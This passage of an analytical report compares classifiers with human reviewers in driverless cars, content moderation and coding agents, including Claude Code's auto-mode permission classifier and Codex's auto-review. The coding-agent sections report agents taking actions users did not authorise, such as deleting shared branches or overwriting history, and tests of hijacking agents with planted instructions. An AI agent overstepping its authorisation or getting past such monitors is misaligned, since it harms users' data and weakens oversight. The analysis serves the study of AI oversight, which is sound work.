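The main argument against the ban is that nobody was hurt. When the IIHS study came out in July, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway-safety offices, urged people to judge driverless cars by consistent data over millions of miles and not to overreact to a single viral video. Human drivers stray into work zones too, and the DMV did not cite their rate for comparison when it gave its reasons. The ban may also do harm if it moves passengers into human-driven cars that crash more often.

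But the DMV had more evidence than one video. Waymo's cars had made the same mistake many times, the company had changed its software to prevent it, and then three cars made it again in one place. Crash rates would have been a poor basis for the decision. None of the three cars hit anything, so the Route 101 incident would not have raised a crash rate, although road workers on foot could have been in their path. And Waymo's published 82% doesn't cover freeways, so it can't show that the cars were safer there than human drivers. For a fault like this, counting entries into closed work zones gives an earlier warning than counting injuries.

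Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must show its cars reliably handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before driverless freeway rides can resume. The DMV has given no timeline. Freeway tests with a specialist in the car will provide some evidence, but they have the same problem as disengagements. If the specialist takes over as the car approaches a closed lane, nobody can be sure whether the car would have stopped. Closed-course trials, which Waymo already uses when it expands, avoid this problem because the engineers can let the car make the mistake. But a staged closure tests only the arrangements of cones and signs that the engineers thought to set up.

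## Content moderation in 2020 and after: promotion without a trial

YouTube and Facebook gave their classifiers more authority in March 2020 because the pandemic had sent their human reviewers home. Neither company first ran a trial comparable to Waymo's test miles. Both published figures from before and after the change, so the episode is a natural experiment, though a messy one.

Moderators decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules and take it down if it does. A miss is a harmful post that stays up, and a false alarm is the removal of a post that broke no rule.

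### From flagging to removing

Before the pandemic, YouTube's software flagged potentially harmful videos and sent them to roughly 10,000 reviewers (Tubefilter, 2020), who decided whether to remove them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the reviewers cleared millions of wrongly flagged videos every quarter.

On 16 March 2020 YouTube announced that its software would start removing some videos without human review. It chose to over-remove. Removing only what its remaining reviewers had time to check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. YouTube accepted the lowest accuracy in child safety and violent extremism, where it most wanted to avoid missing harmful videos. Removals in those areas more than tripled and included harmless videos of dares and challenges.

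Accepting more wrongful removals to miss fewer harmful videos is defensible if a missed video can hurt a child and creators can get wrongly removed videos restored. YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals. It also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules.

The first two columns below combine totals from Tubefilter, appeal counts from MyJoyOnline, and reinstatements from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The last column uses figures for a later quarter that Google's *Transparency Report* had published by March 2025.

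| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 | 482,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 | 72,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 15% |

Child safety became the most common reason for removal, accounting for 3.8 million videos. About two thirds of the removed videos had been viewed ten times or fewer, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Many of the removals, right or wrong, therefore affected very few viewers.

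### Where Facebook's enforcement fell

Facebook also relied more on software, but in some categories it removed less. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explained that the company depended on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury and posts that exploited children. Those reviewers also helped improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies. If a reviewer doesn't identify the first post, the software has nothing to match the copies against.

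The table counts the posts Facebook acted on, for example by removing them or covering them with a warning. The figures come from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) and Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
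| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 809,000 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

On Facebook itself, the company acted on 5 million suicide and self-injury posts in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and 911,000 in the second, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. But reviewers were at work for most of the first quarter of 2020, so their absence can't explain most of the first and larger drop. The Instagram figures are more convincing because enforcement there fell when reviewers left and recovered as they came back. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, later revised some of its 2020 figures, as it records in *Corrections and adjustments*.

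### What the natural experiment can show

The rise in successful appeals at YouTube is good evidence that the software made more false alarms than the old arrangement had. The share of removals that creators appealed barely changed, so more frequent appeals alone don't explain the rise. But creators who hadn't received a strike had less reason to appeal, so those who did appeal may have had stronger cases. According to its *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, Google also stopped counting appeals against measures other than removal, such as age limits, in June 2020, which makes comparisons with older reports uncertain.

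Because 97% of removals were never appealed, the 50% success rate of appeals doesn't mean that half of all removals were wrong. The 161,000 reinstated videos are closer to a minimum count of false alarms, and the true number could be far higher. If the software removed one million harmless videos that reviewers would normally have cleared, wrongful removals would outnumber reinstatements by about six to one.

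YouTube also lowered the software's threshold for removal at the same time as it took out human review, so its figures don't measure how accurate the software would have been on its own at the old threshold. At Facebook, engineers extended the hate speech software to more languages in the same months, so the missing reviewers don't fully explain the increase there. People in lockdown probably also posted different things.

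The largest gap in the evidence concerns misses, the rule-breaking posts that the software fails to catch. To measure them, Facebook checks a sample of views and estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break its rules. In the second quarter of 2020, it couldn't do this for nudity or for violent and graphic content. It also often couldn't offer appeals, which help reveal wrongful removals. Facebook therefore had less evidence about both kinds of error when it gave its software more authority.

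YouTube could have estimated some of the damage beforehand from reviewers' past decisions on videos its software had flagged, which showed how often a flag was wrong. Using those decisions is much like shadow use, except that they don't cover videos the software did not flag.

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. He said machines could not be as precise as people, who were needed for finer judgements about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. Neither company had announced an error rate at which people would take over again. Reviewers returned as they became able to work.

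### Meta narrows what its classifiers may do

In January 2025 Meta took some authority away from its classifiers. It limited automatic enforcement to illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less serious violations, it would generally wait for a user to report the post before acting.

EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that wrongful removals fell by half within months, while total removals fell by as much as 50% in some categories. Social Media Today objects that less enforcement inevitably means fewer mistakes. A company that removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, can halve its mistakes by removing only 500 at the same error rate. But in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported a drop of more than 75% in enforcement mistakes in the United States. That is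 larger than the reported fall in removals, so accuracy probably improved as well, although the two figures cover different places and periods.

It is harder to tell whether misses increased. Meta reported that prevalence was steady in most categories, but by the third quarter it had risen for nudity and violent content on both platforms and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples. That may be right, but if so, the figures from before and after those changes aren't fully comparable. The Danish publication *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, from Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet, cites an estimate by Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025.

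While Meta was narrowing automatic enforcement, it was automating decisions about whether changes to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp could harm users' privacy or safety. By June 2025 it had begun to replace most of its internal risk reviews of new features with AI, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Wrongly approving a feature can affect more people than wrongly removing a post, which affects its author and audience, because a bad feature can reach everyone on the platform. Users also cannot appeal against the approval.

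### Replacing moderators in 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its moderation in the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would rely less on outside contractors such as Accenture. Meta (2026) argues that AI is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic material, and to scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages. People will still decide appeals against account closures and what to report to the police.

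Meta has now published a condition for promotion, which it had not done in 2020. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to let AI decide first only where it has consistently beaten the existing systems in every test, including a comparison with Meta's most experienced reviewers. This is stricter than a non-inferiority margin, which would let the AI be slightly worse. But Meta doesn't give the accuracy a model must reach. Meta says it can quickly adjust a deployed model that starts to do badly, but it sets no condition for returning the decision to people.

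In one early test, the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes, so it did better on both kinds of error. Meta also says the AI stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. That figure is less informative because it doesn't count false alarms or the scams that reviewers catch and the AI misses.

By June the AI was handling half of the requests that used to go to human reviewers, according to heise online, which cites the Financial Times. Meta planned to raise this share to 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. In the company's own tests, the AI made 13% fewer errors on average than people and found 10% more violations. People could still be better in some categories, since the error figure is an average.

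Some employees told the newspaper that the change was too fast, that the AI was blocking harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate measures of the AI's performance. Meta rejects these criticisms and denies that it wants the savings, reportedly billions of dollars, to help pay for its AI investments. It has told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. The new model should have to pass the same tests.

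*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that people who had lost their accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise that people make the final decision in such cases. It could also be illegal in the EU, where Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on users' complaints and forbids platforms to make them by automated means alone.

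TikTok cut its trust and safety staff in 2026 for the second year in a row, with layoffs in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe (The Straits Times, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, 2026). In Dublin it planned a net loss of about 300 jobs, after the creation of 320 new posts (The Irish Times, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*, 2026). A spokesperson quoted by Fletcher (2026), in *TikTok considers 300 more job cuts in Ireland*, called the plan a restructuring that would also create new roles. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that the platforms are moving some of the lost work elsewhere, so AI is not taking over all of it.

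Dismissed TikTok moderators in Britain are fighting the cuts. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, describes moderators as the "front line" of the platform's safety. They have an interest in keeping their jobs, but they have also seen which posts the software gets wrong, which few other people outside the company's management have.

### Error rates and their denominators

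According to the European Commission, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. But an error rate depends heavily on what the company divides the errors by. In YouTube's later quarter, the 72,000 reinstated videos were 15% of appeals but only 0.8% of removals.

Meta's global figures, which it publishes separately from its DSA reports, have the same problem. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted, and that about one removal in ten was a mistake. The first figure is much smaller because it divides the mistakes by hundreds of billions of posts, most of which were never likely to be removed. For every 100 billion posts, 0.1% is 100 million wrongful removals. The second figure is the useful one for judging a classifier that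 removes posts, though it leaves out the harmful posts that stay up.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the DSA doesn't define accuracy. If a platform defined it as the share of removals it had not reversed on appeal, YouTube's accuracy would have been 98.6% in the spring of 2020, when half of all appeals succeeded. Facebook could have scored higher simply because it offered so few appeals.

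Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose using successful appeals only to establish a minimum number of wrongful removals. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal. If the reversals were correct, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong and the platform has broken its promise, even if the people who appealed are not typical. It has still broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were mistaken or made for some other reason, such as new evidence. A result below 3% would not show that the platform kept its promise, since most people never appeal. The method is still theoretical, and it needs a target fixed in advance, which the DSA does not require.

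Averages can hide failures too. Suppose a platform makes 990,000 decisions in English with 1% errors, and 10,000 in Maltese with 30% errors. Its overall error rate is 1.3%. A three-month average can also hide a short breakdown. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta disclosed that a bug had more than doubled its false alarms for a very brief period in late 2025, though its error rate was otherwise steady. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI has the same blind spots as the AI that removes posts, it won't detect the violations the other one missed.

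The EU's new reporting template asks for results by language, but many platforms left them out of their first reports, which covered the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares those reports with 630 million records of individual decisions that eight platforms sent to an EU database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Outside researchers therefore can't use the database to identify decisions that Meta's software made alone.

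## Coding agents: a classifier in place of the user's approval

An AI coding agent is a program that does programming work on someone's computer by reading files, editing them and running commands. Most commands, such as running a test, are harmless, but one that deletes the wrong folder or uploads a password can do permanent damage. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user used to decide which commands could run. Since August 2026 a classifier has decided this by default on several subscription plans. Anthropic first compared the classifier with more than 1,000 people on the same dangerous commands, whereas YouTube and Facebook gave their classifiers a larger role in 2020 without a trial.

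### Why users stopped reading the prompts

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people who have to click "approve" over and over stop paying close attention. Users accepted 93% of the prompts at that time. By August they were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

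Users' settings are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if only 3% were worth stopping. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off.

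*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully checked the code an agent wrote were not significantly less likely to do this. Developers who gave agents more freedom in security and compliance work also approved more actions without close review, so approval prompts may get the least attention where agents have the most freedom.

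### Rules first, then the classifier, then the user

Auto mode is the setting in which the classifier takes the user's place. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, gives the order of decisions when the agent requests an action:

1. Written rules come first. Users and their employers can list actions that Claude Code must always refuse, always allow or always ask about.
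2. The agent may read files and edit most files in the project folder without any further check.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands and network access.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. Once the user approves an action, the classifier takes over again.

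Auto mode suspends the broadest of the users' own "always allow" rules, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. The other written rules still apply, and the classifier decides only on actions they don't cover. The user used to make those decisions and is now the fallback.

If the classifier returns no result, perhaps because the check timed out, Claude Code blocks the action. When Gmail's spam checks were overloaded, Gmail instead delivered the mail with a warning. Both choices make sense, because an unscanned email does nothing until someone opens it, while a command takes effect at once.

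The return to manual approval in step 5 is a reversal condition, but it counts only blocks. It can detect a classifier that is too strict, or an agent that keeps attempting something dangerous. It misses a classifier that is too lenient, because that classifier blocks very little.

The classifier is a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it shouldn't. It must judge whether the user authorised each action. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the user had asked for exactly that deletion, the classifier should allow it. Under Anthropic's rules, the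 classifier should block a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, whatever the user has said.

### The first error rates

Anthropic published the classifier's first error rates in March 2026, when auto mode was an optional preview. The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second re-examines whatever the first flagged, using more careful reasoning, and can let it through.

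| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 8,100 false alarms per 100,000 actions and lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. At that rate, the second stage is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than about 780 false alarms.

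That isn't obviously true, since a false alarm usually just makes the agent try once more, while a miss could destroy a user's database. But the stricter setting would also bring back the approval prompts. With the first stage alone, a session would reach twenty false blocks after about 235 checked actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. After twenty false blocks, Claude Code would go back to asking for approval from a user who may no longer be reading the prompts.

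The 17% is the most important of these figures and the least certain. It represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. They leave out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic's engineers tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix they found did more harm than good. They wrote that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to auto mode was "arguably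 a regression".

### 1,053 people and the same commands

The March figures had no human baseline. For the August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text of the prompt had changed.

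The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how many commands only one of the two had stopped, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

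Unlike two separate percentages, this paired design shows what each judge would add to the other. If Claude Code had run a command only when the classifier and the person both approved, it would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone (89.0%). Users would have had to keep answering every prompt to catch those six.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, and the difference is unlikely to be chance. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too, so a second check by an ordinary user is less likely to catch those commands than the ones the classifier already blocks.

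The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

### What the study doesn't settle

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Developers whose own data is at risk may read the prompts more carefully, and they also know which folders are disposable. But the testers knew they were in a study, which could have made them more careful than usual. Developers would have to catch more than six times as many commands as the testers did to match the classifier, so the setting probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

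The kind of command matters more. The study used clearly dangerous commands, but the classifier is known to be weak at judging actions that are harmful only if the user didn't intend them. Users know what they intended, so they may do better relative to the classifier on these cases, which the study left out.

Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw, either. If there were only ten, a single command that the classifier always allowed would account for nearly all of its misses. The 1,053 trials would then be good evidence about people's attention but weak evidence about how the classifier handles other commands.

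The study also didn't measure false alarms, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The 0.4% figure from March suggests this one is far more selective. But that figure came from an earlier version and the staff of an AI company, whose work may not resemble a bank's or a hospital's. Anthropic ran the study and sells the product. It published enough numbers to rebuild the table, but outsiders can't check the commands themselves.

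Anthropic also studied harm in real use, but this evidence is weaker. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, judging how much harm each one did and whether the user had asked for it. The agent had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

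These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions with manual approval and 100,000 in auto mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the first group and 3,000 of the second. Then 63 sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode would be harmful, so auto mode would be slightly worse. If the systems flagged both groups equally often, auto mode would be much better. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which case is closer to the truth without the number of sessions behind each percentage. Users also chose their own mode in those months, and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

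### Tests by outsiders

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode that spring on tasks whose scope or risk they had deliberately left unclear. It missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions, including some that never reached the classifier. The classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions it judged and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. It blocked both kinds about equally often, so on these tasks it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Ji and colleagues say the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose much harder cases. But it supports the suspicion that the 89% applies only to clear cases.

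Three other tests used deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found that the classifier missed 12% of Apollo's synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, reported that none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. Later in August, an independent researcher named Rehberger succeeded in three or four out of five attempts but cautioned that his samples were small, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

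Trajectory Labs' finding of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence about the classifier than it looks. The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and if only the scenarios count as independent trials, the true success rate could still be about 4%. With the permission checks switched off, the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average because the models themselves resisted nearly all of them, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch.

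Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier is better than constant prompts. But he points out that it still misses 11%, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents where they can't reach any data or tools that could do harm.

### Better than people who aren't reading

If users stop only one dangerous command in seven, a company can let the classifier decide instead or try to make users better reviewers. The argument for the classifier is that its decisions should be compared with what users actually do, and many had stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of sessions began with the prompts off, so in those the classifier doesn't replace a person's review. If Anthropic had kept the old prompts while it designed better ones, dangerous commands would have kept getting through.

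The case against replacing the user's approval with a classifier is that the permission prompts were a poor test of people's judgment. They interrupted developers dozens or hundreds of times a day, usually about something routine. People seem to push back more when they are asked to approve a plan. In Anthropic's own data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of single permission prompts.

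That comparison is an imperfect measure of attention, because people reject plans when they prefer a different design, and most single commands deserve approval. Still, a plan comes up once per task, when the user is already thinking about the task, and a user who reads it may notice a dangerous step that an hour later they would have approved without checking.

Asking less often would not be enough by itself. Even early in a session, before much fatigue could have built up, the testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands. It might help more if prompts stated in plain words what a command would delete or where it would send data. One developer in the approval survey wanted more information before approving. None of these studies tested people who get a few well-explained requests instead of a stream of commands, so it's hard to say how good human review could be.

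A company can use both the classifier and the user's approval. If the classifier handles routine commands, users have more attention for the few that matter, and a written rule can require their approval for those. A useful trial would randomly assign developers, working in their own projects, to the classifier alone or to the classifier plus an approval prompt for the most dangerous kinds of action. It would then count the harms in all sessions, flagged or not, and the safe actions that each arrangement blocked or delayed.

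For now, the August study is good evidence for replacing the routine approval prompt, at least for clearly dangerous commands. We can learn almost nothing from it about careful human review, because so few of the testers reviewed carefully.

### From preview to default

Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This advice is easier to overlook under the new default, because every session starts in auto mode, even one that will touch a live system. The classifier does block releasing new software to production by default, unless the user has asked for that specific action. Administrators can also add rules that force a prompt, or turn auto mode off.

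Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* first introduced the feature as an opt-in preview and recommended running it in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, though people who had already chosen another default could keep theirs. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

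Newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. Manual approval is still the default for organisations that use the special configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and for automated runs. Because no user is present in an automated run, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the organisation has arranged for it in advance. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The August study covered only Claude Code, so it is less direct evidence for those apps.

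### How Codex handles approvals

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on limiting what it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default Codex has no network access and the operating system confines it to a sandbox, typically the current project. Commands inside the sandbox run without approval. When Codex needs to do something outside it, it asks for approval from the user or, if Auto-review is turned on, from a second AI agent.

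*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but the reviewing agent approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so users were interrupted 3 times instead of 720.

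In OpenAI's tests the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic actions that went too far, close to the 89% for Claude Code. The two companies used different cases, so the figures don't establish which reviewer is better. OpenAI also reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Some of the other 0.9% may have been correct refusals rather than false alarms, if OpenAI's users are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers were.

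Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does, including the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands. This can help it tell, for example, whether the agent found a file name in the project or made it up. Anthropic tried giving its classifier this kind of information, and the classifier did worse on overreaching actions.

The two products also count refusals differently. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent if, while working on a single instruction, it is refused three times in a row or ten times in the last fifty reviews. Claude Code's limit of twenty covers the whole session, so a long session can reach it even if the classifier refuses only a small share of requests. Codex's limit of ten in fifty counts only recent reviews, so reaching it is a better sign that something has just gone wrong. A Codex user can approve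 a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

OpenAI warns that Auto-review is not a security guarantee and that it reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. If the agent overwrites a day's unsaved work inside the project folder, Auto-review does not check that action. The sandbox limits the damage to what is inside it, even when Auto-review makes a mistake. OpenAI therefore advises users who face too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox to cover their normal work, rather than teach Auto-review to keep approving them.

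## What counted as enough evidence

The organisations in the eight cases accepted very different evidence before they let a model decide. The table lists the main test in each case. Clinical software has two rows because Epic's sepsis model and IDx-DR reached patients in different ways.

| Case | What the model replaced | Comparator | Endpoint | Size | Who ran it | Pass mark fixed in advance? | What passed to the model |
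|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (TREC 2005) | Written rules | Other filters | Labels checked by people | 318,482 messages | Organisers under NIST | No | Sorting of most mail |
| Pap smears (AutoPap, 1998) | First human reading | Ordinary laboratory practice | Expert review of disputed slides | Over 25,000 slides | The maker | None reported | Clearing up to 25% of slides |
| Mammograms (MASAI) | Second radiologist, for most women | Two radiologists | Interval cancers | 105,934 women | Lund University | Yes, a 20% margin | The number of readers |
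| Sepsis alerts (Epic) | Nothing | Clinicians' own timing | Recorded sepsis | 38,455 hospital stays, after adoption | Michigan researchers | No | When to alert staff |
| Eye screening (IDx-DR) | Specialist's examination | Fixed targets | Grading by a reading centre | 819 patients | The maker | Yes | Diagnosis, if the photographs are readable |
| Prescriptions (Doctronic) | Physician's approval | The company's physicians | Agreement | 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per drug group | The maker, reporting to Utah | Only the count | Nothing in phase one, most renewals later |
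| Driverless cars (Waymo) | Human driver | Average local drivers | Injury crashes | 271.3 million miles | Waymo, with a separate IIHS analysis | No public figure | All driving in its domain |
| Moderation (2020) | Human reviewer | None | Appeals, afterwards | No trial | Nobody | No | Some removals |
| Coding agents (Claude Code) | User's approval | Paid testers | Dangerous commands stopped | 1,053 commands | Anthropic | None reported | Most actions that rules leave open |

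Classifiers with stronger evidence behind them did not get more authority. The Swedish trial randomised more than 100,000 women, yet a radiologist still reads every image, while YouTube let software remove videos without any trial. Part of this difference is reasonable, because a missed cancer can't be undone the way a removed video can be restored. But an unsafe prescription can also do lasting harm, and the only evidence Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires is a set number of patients.

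### Agreement with people

Agreement is a popular measure because a company can calculate it the same day, without waiting for outcomes. When Utah's medical board objected to the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce invited its members to help review how often the AI and the physicians agreed.

Suppose 1,000 patients ask for renewals, 20 of which would be unsafe, and the reviewing physician judges every case correctly:

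| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sends the case to a physician | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| AI renews | 15 | 945 | 960 |

The AI and the physician agree on 950 of 1,000 cases (95%), but the AI misses 15 of the 20 unsafe renewals. A program that renewed everything would have higher agreement, at 98%. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, accounts for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance. Chance agreement here is 0.02 × 0.04 + 0.98 × 0.96, or about 0.942, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.942)/(1 − 0.942), or about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The most useful figure is still sensitivity, the share of unsafe renewals the AI caught, which is 5 out of 20.

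An agreement rate can also understate a model's performance. Doctronic's proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the company's study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of them, but all of those count as failures in an agreement rate. The headline figure of 99.2% is for treatment plans, which matched in all but about 4 visits, so at least 91 of the roughly 95 patients with different diagnoses had matching plans. The plans were presumably easy to agree on because many minor illnesses call for the same treatment.

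Reviewers in the Utah pilot also score each disagreement for risk. This is better than counting disagreements, since one dangerous renewal matters more than ten requests for another blood test. But it still misses dangers that both the AI and the physician overlook. Only an independent outcome, such as a biopsy result or a crash, can reveal those.

### The comparator in practice

A model should have to beat the rule or person it would actually replace. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relies on this principle when it says that requiring full medical records would hold Doctronic to a standard that several ordinary channels do not meet. But it also says there are limited precise national data on how closely clinicians review renewals, so it is comparing the AI with a practice that nobody has measured well. The ordinary channels also have information that a text chat lacks,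 since an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them.

The main objection to comparing a model with current practice is that this rewards neglect. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 80% of dangerous cases when they have five minutes for each. The company then cuts the time to ten seconds, and they catch 30%. A model that catches 50% now looks like an improvement, but only because the company cut the review time.

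This can happen without bad faith. According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code's command-line users who had written a rule approving some commands in advance was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks in mid-2026, so an unchanged classifier would have looked better each month compared with real users.

The company therefore needs to compare the model with both current practice and reviewers who have enough time. The first comparison shows whether switching now would reduce harm. In the example it would, because the model catches 50% of dangerous cases and current reviewers catch 30%. The second shows what the company loses by not fixing the review, which here is 30 of every 100 dangerous cases. The model should not take over if the company can afford five-minute reviews, but otherwise rejecting the model leaves people worse off.

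### From second check to first decision

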